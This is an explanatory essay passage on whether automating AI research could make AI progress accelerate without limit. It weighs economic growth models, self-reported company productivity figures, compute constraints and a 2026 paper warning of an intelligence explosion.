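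Michael Kremer saw the same history as one continuous acceleration. According to Ord, Kremer (1993) found that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an *a* of about 2. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. This feedback ended in the twentieth century, when greater wealth stopped leading people to have more children. AI could restore it, because a company with more money can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

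In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the economy. He argued that a singularity depends on whether computing can replace other inputs or only works alongside them. If it can replace them, computing should account for a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, productivity should grow faster every decade, and capital's share of income should rise. If it can't, the inputs that improve slowly will limit growth. Most of his tests, which relied mainly on postwar American data, came out negative. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth hadn't accelerated, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

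His data end before companies adopted the language models of the 2020s, but newer evidence points the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A runaway that began inside AI companies would show up late in such surveys, so this one is a better guide to the economy so far than to *a*.

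The economist John Quiggin made a related objection to Kurzweil in *Singularity draft review* (2005). He contrasted fast progress in computing with slow progress elsewhere, and he argued from the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly purchases respond to price. If people buy exactly twice as much computing when its price halves, their spending on it stays the same, and computing remains the same fraction of the economy however cheap it gets. If that fraction is 3% and computing per dollar improves by 40% a year, computing makes a large but constant contribution to growth of about 1.2 percentage points a year. In *Singularity review repost* (2012), Quiggin saw no need to change much, and he reissued the review in October 2026 as "The Singularity has been postponed".

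Recent spending on AI chips is a problem for Quiggin's argument. If the 2.5-fold gain in performance per dollar between early 2023 and late 2025 had caused the whole 40-fold rise in the performance sold, the elasticity would be about 4, far above the 1 at which spending stays constant. Much of the new demand came from better models and investors' hopes, so the true figure is probably lower. The argument still applies to the rest of the economy, where cheap computing has to be useful before it can raise growth.

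### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI in research. Most of these are self-reported.

| Finding | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| AI completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier | Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work |
| AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026 | Anthropic's internal records |
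| Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic's internal records |
| AI made Anthropic's staff about 4 times as productive | the staff's own estimates |
| AI made technical workers 1.4 to 2 times as productive | the workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running its internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
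| Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before | METR's estimate |

Lines of code are a poor measure of research because AI makes code easy to produce, and people often misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. The evidence still clearly points toward AI raising productivity, and it has changed quickly since that trial.

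Anthropic reported that AI was leading a rising share of its work but had not produced a sustained twofold speed-up in its progress. These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, and AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. AI also helps with work that people lead, which may explain why METR's figure is as high as 1.9. But even if AI doubled a company's rate of progress, that wouldn't show that *a* is above 1, which depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

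### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with the data available in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human staff, chips and all other outside inputs stayed constant, that is, whether *a* is above 1.

They assume returns to research of 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling the efficiency of the software raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research, so those 4.5 points would have to make research twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

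The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that stretch, each point added about 9%. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and the 1.4 to 2 times range from METR's survey would give only 2% to 4% per point.

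A gain of 9% is about three-fifths of the gain required for the loop to sustain itself, which implies that *a* is about 0.6 if researchers don't crowd one another and about 0.8 if λ is ½. Lower estimates of productivity give lower values of *a*. On this evidence, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

Different assumptions could reverse the result. One estimate the economists cite puts the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below the 9% that Anthropic's staff reported. That 9% is also an average over 16 points, which can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last nine points, the current rate would be 17%, above even the original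 threshold. In a note METR (2026) published on the paper, two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What could hold it back

AI researchers can be copied, but the copies still need chips for their experiments, which took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, a larger AI workforce helps even with a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, most of the added researchers will have to wait for chips to become available.

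Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the September paper, tried to measure this in 2025. They used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute one for the other. Their results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips will support fewer experiments as the models grow.

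Some software improvements may also be worth little without more computing. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that methods for the initial stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm raises capability only if the developer also has more chips, so automating research on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop helping. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for other methods.

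AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. The total computing needed falls by almost half, but further improvements to that step can barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially where a computer can check the result, as in making code run faster. Improvements that need new kinds of data, or judgement about which questions matter, could lag behind.

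More money can relax some of these limits. Companies can spend the revenue from better AI on chips, which allow more experiments. This outer loop makes a runaway easier, but construction and politics limit its speed. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### The case for expecting a runaway

In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automating AI R&D could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more.

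The paper's quantitative argument depends on returns to research. According to 董 (Dong Jing), in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, the paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI took over all the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

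In Jones's model, the outcome depends heavily on where in that range the true value lies. The table assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive, and that efficiency starts out tripling each year.

| Returns to research | Exponent *a* | Efficiency gain needed before progress is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
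| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1,000,000-fold | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1,000-fold | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | about 130-fold | 1.7 years |

All three values are above 1, so growth in the model runs away in every row. But at 1.2, the software has to become a million times more efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and its efficiency may reach a ceiling long before that. Crowding makes the required gains much larger, and if λ is ½, each gain in the third column has to be squared. The paper's figure of a year and a half is shorter than any of these times, perhaps because full automation would add a great many researchers at once.

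The researchers treat the outcome as uncertain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the obstacles they name: limited hardware, work that is hard to automate fully, and diminishing returns. It adds that the industry researchers signed in a personal capacity. Their inside knowledge makes the warning worth taking seriously, but it relies on the same self-reported company figures as before.

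Full automation could also happen without a runaway. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 somebody will have an AI system able to build its own successor. If returns to research were below 1, such a system could exist and each successor would still take longer to improve than the last. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 8%.

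### What reading of *a* would settle it

We can't infer the value of *a* from fast progress alone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number similar to the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder that improvement makes further progress. If the number is above 1, improvements multiply from one generation of AI to the next. A company that spends heavily can progress very fast even if the number is below 1, and a runaway that has just begun can look like ordinary growth.

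Measuring a single company may not be enough either, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would run away alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

The most direct test would hold staff, chips and budget fixed and change only the AI model that researchers use. Opus 4.8, for example, scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7. If research teams randomly assigned to Opus 4.8 got 15% more done than teams assigned to Opus 4.7, that would meet the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues. Companies could reduce the other uncertainties by publishing how fast their software efficiency grows and how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Outsiders currently have almost no data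 on how much goes to running AI.

A single measurement of *a* above 1 would be evidence for a runaway but couldn't prove it. Ord shows that growth towards infinity depends on what happens at every later level, so a loop that is strong now may still weaken. He also finds that such growth requires the *generation time*, the time it takes to build one improved system and put it to work on the next, to shrink towards zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines takes decades. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth eventually settles into a fast exponential, as in the speed explosion with a fixed part in each cycle. The strongest evidence for a lasting runaway would be values of *a* clearly above 1 over several generations, with outside inputs held fixed, generation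 times still falling, and gains that extend to work no computer can grade. If *a* stayed below 1 when machines did nearly all the research, that would be strong evidence against a runaway.

Progress could still be fast with a value below 1. Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and that full automation multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand, which speeds up research 32-fold if λ is ½. Each further percentage gain would then take longer than the last, so there would be no runaway. But if software efficiency had been tripling each year before automation, it would grow 100,000-fold in about 15 months, a gain that would take more than ten years at the old pace.
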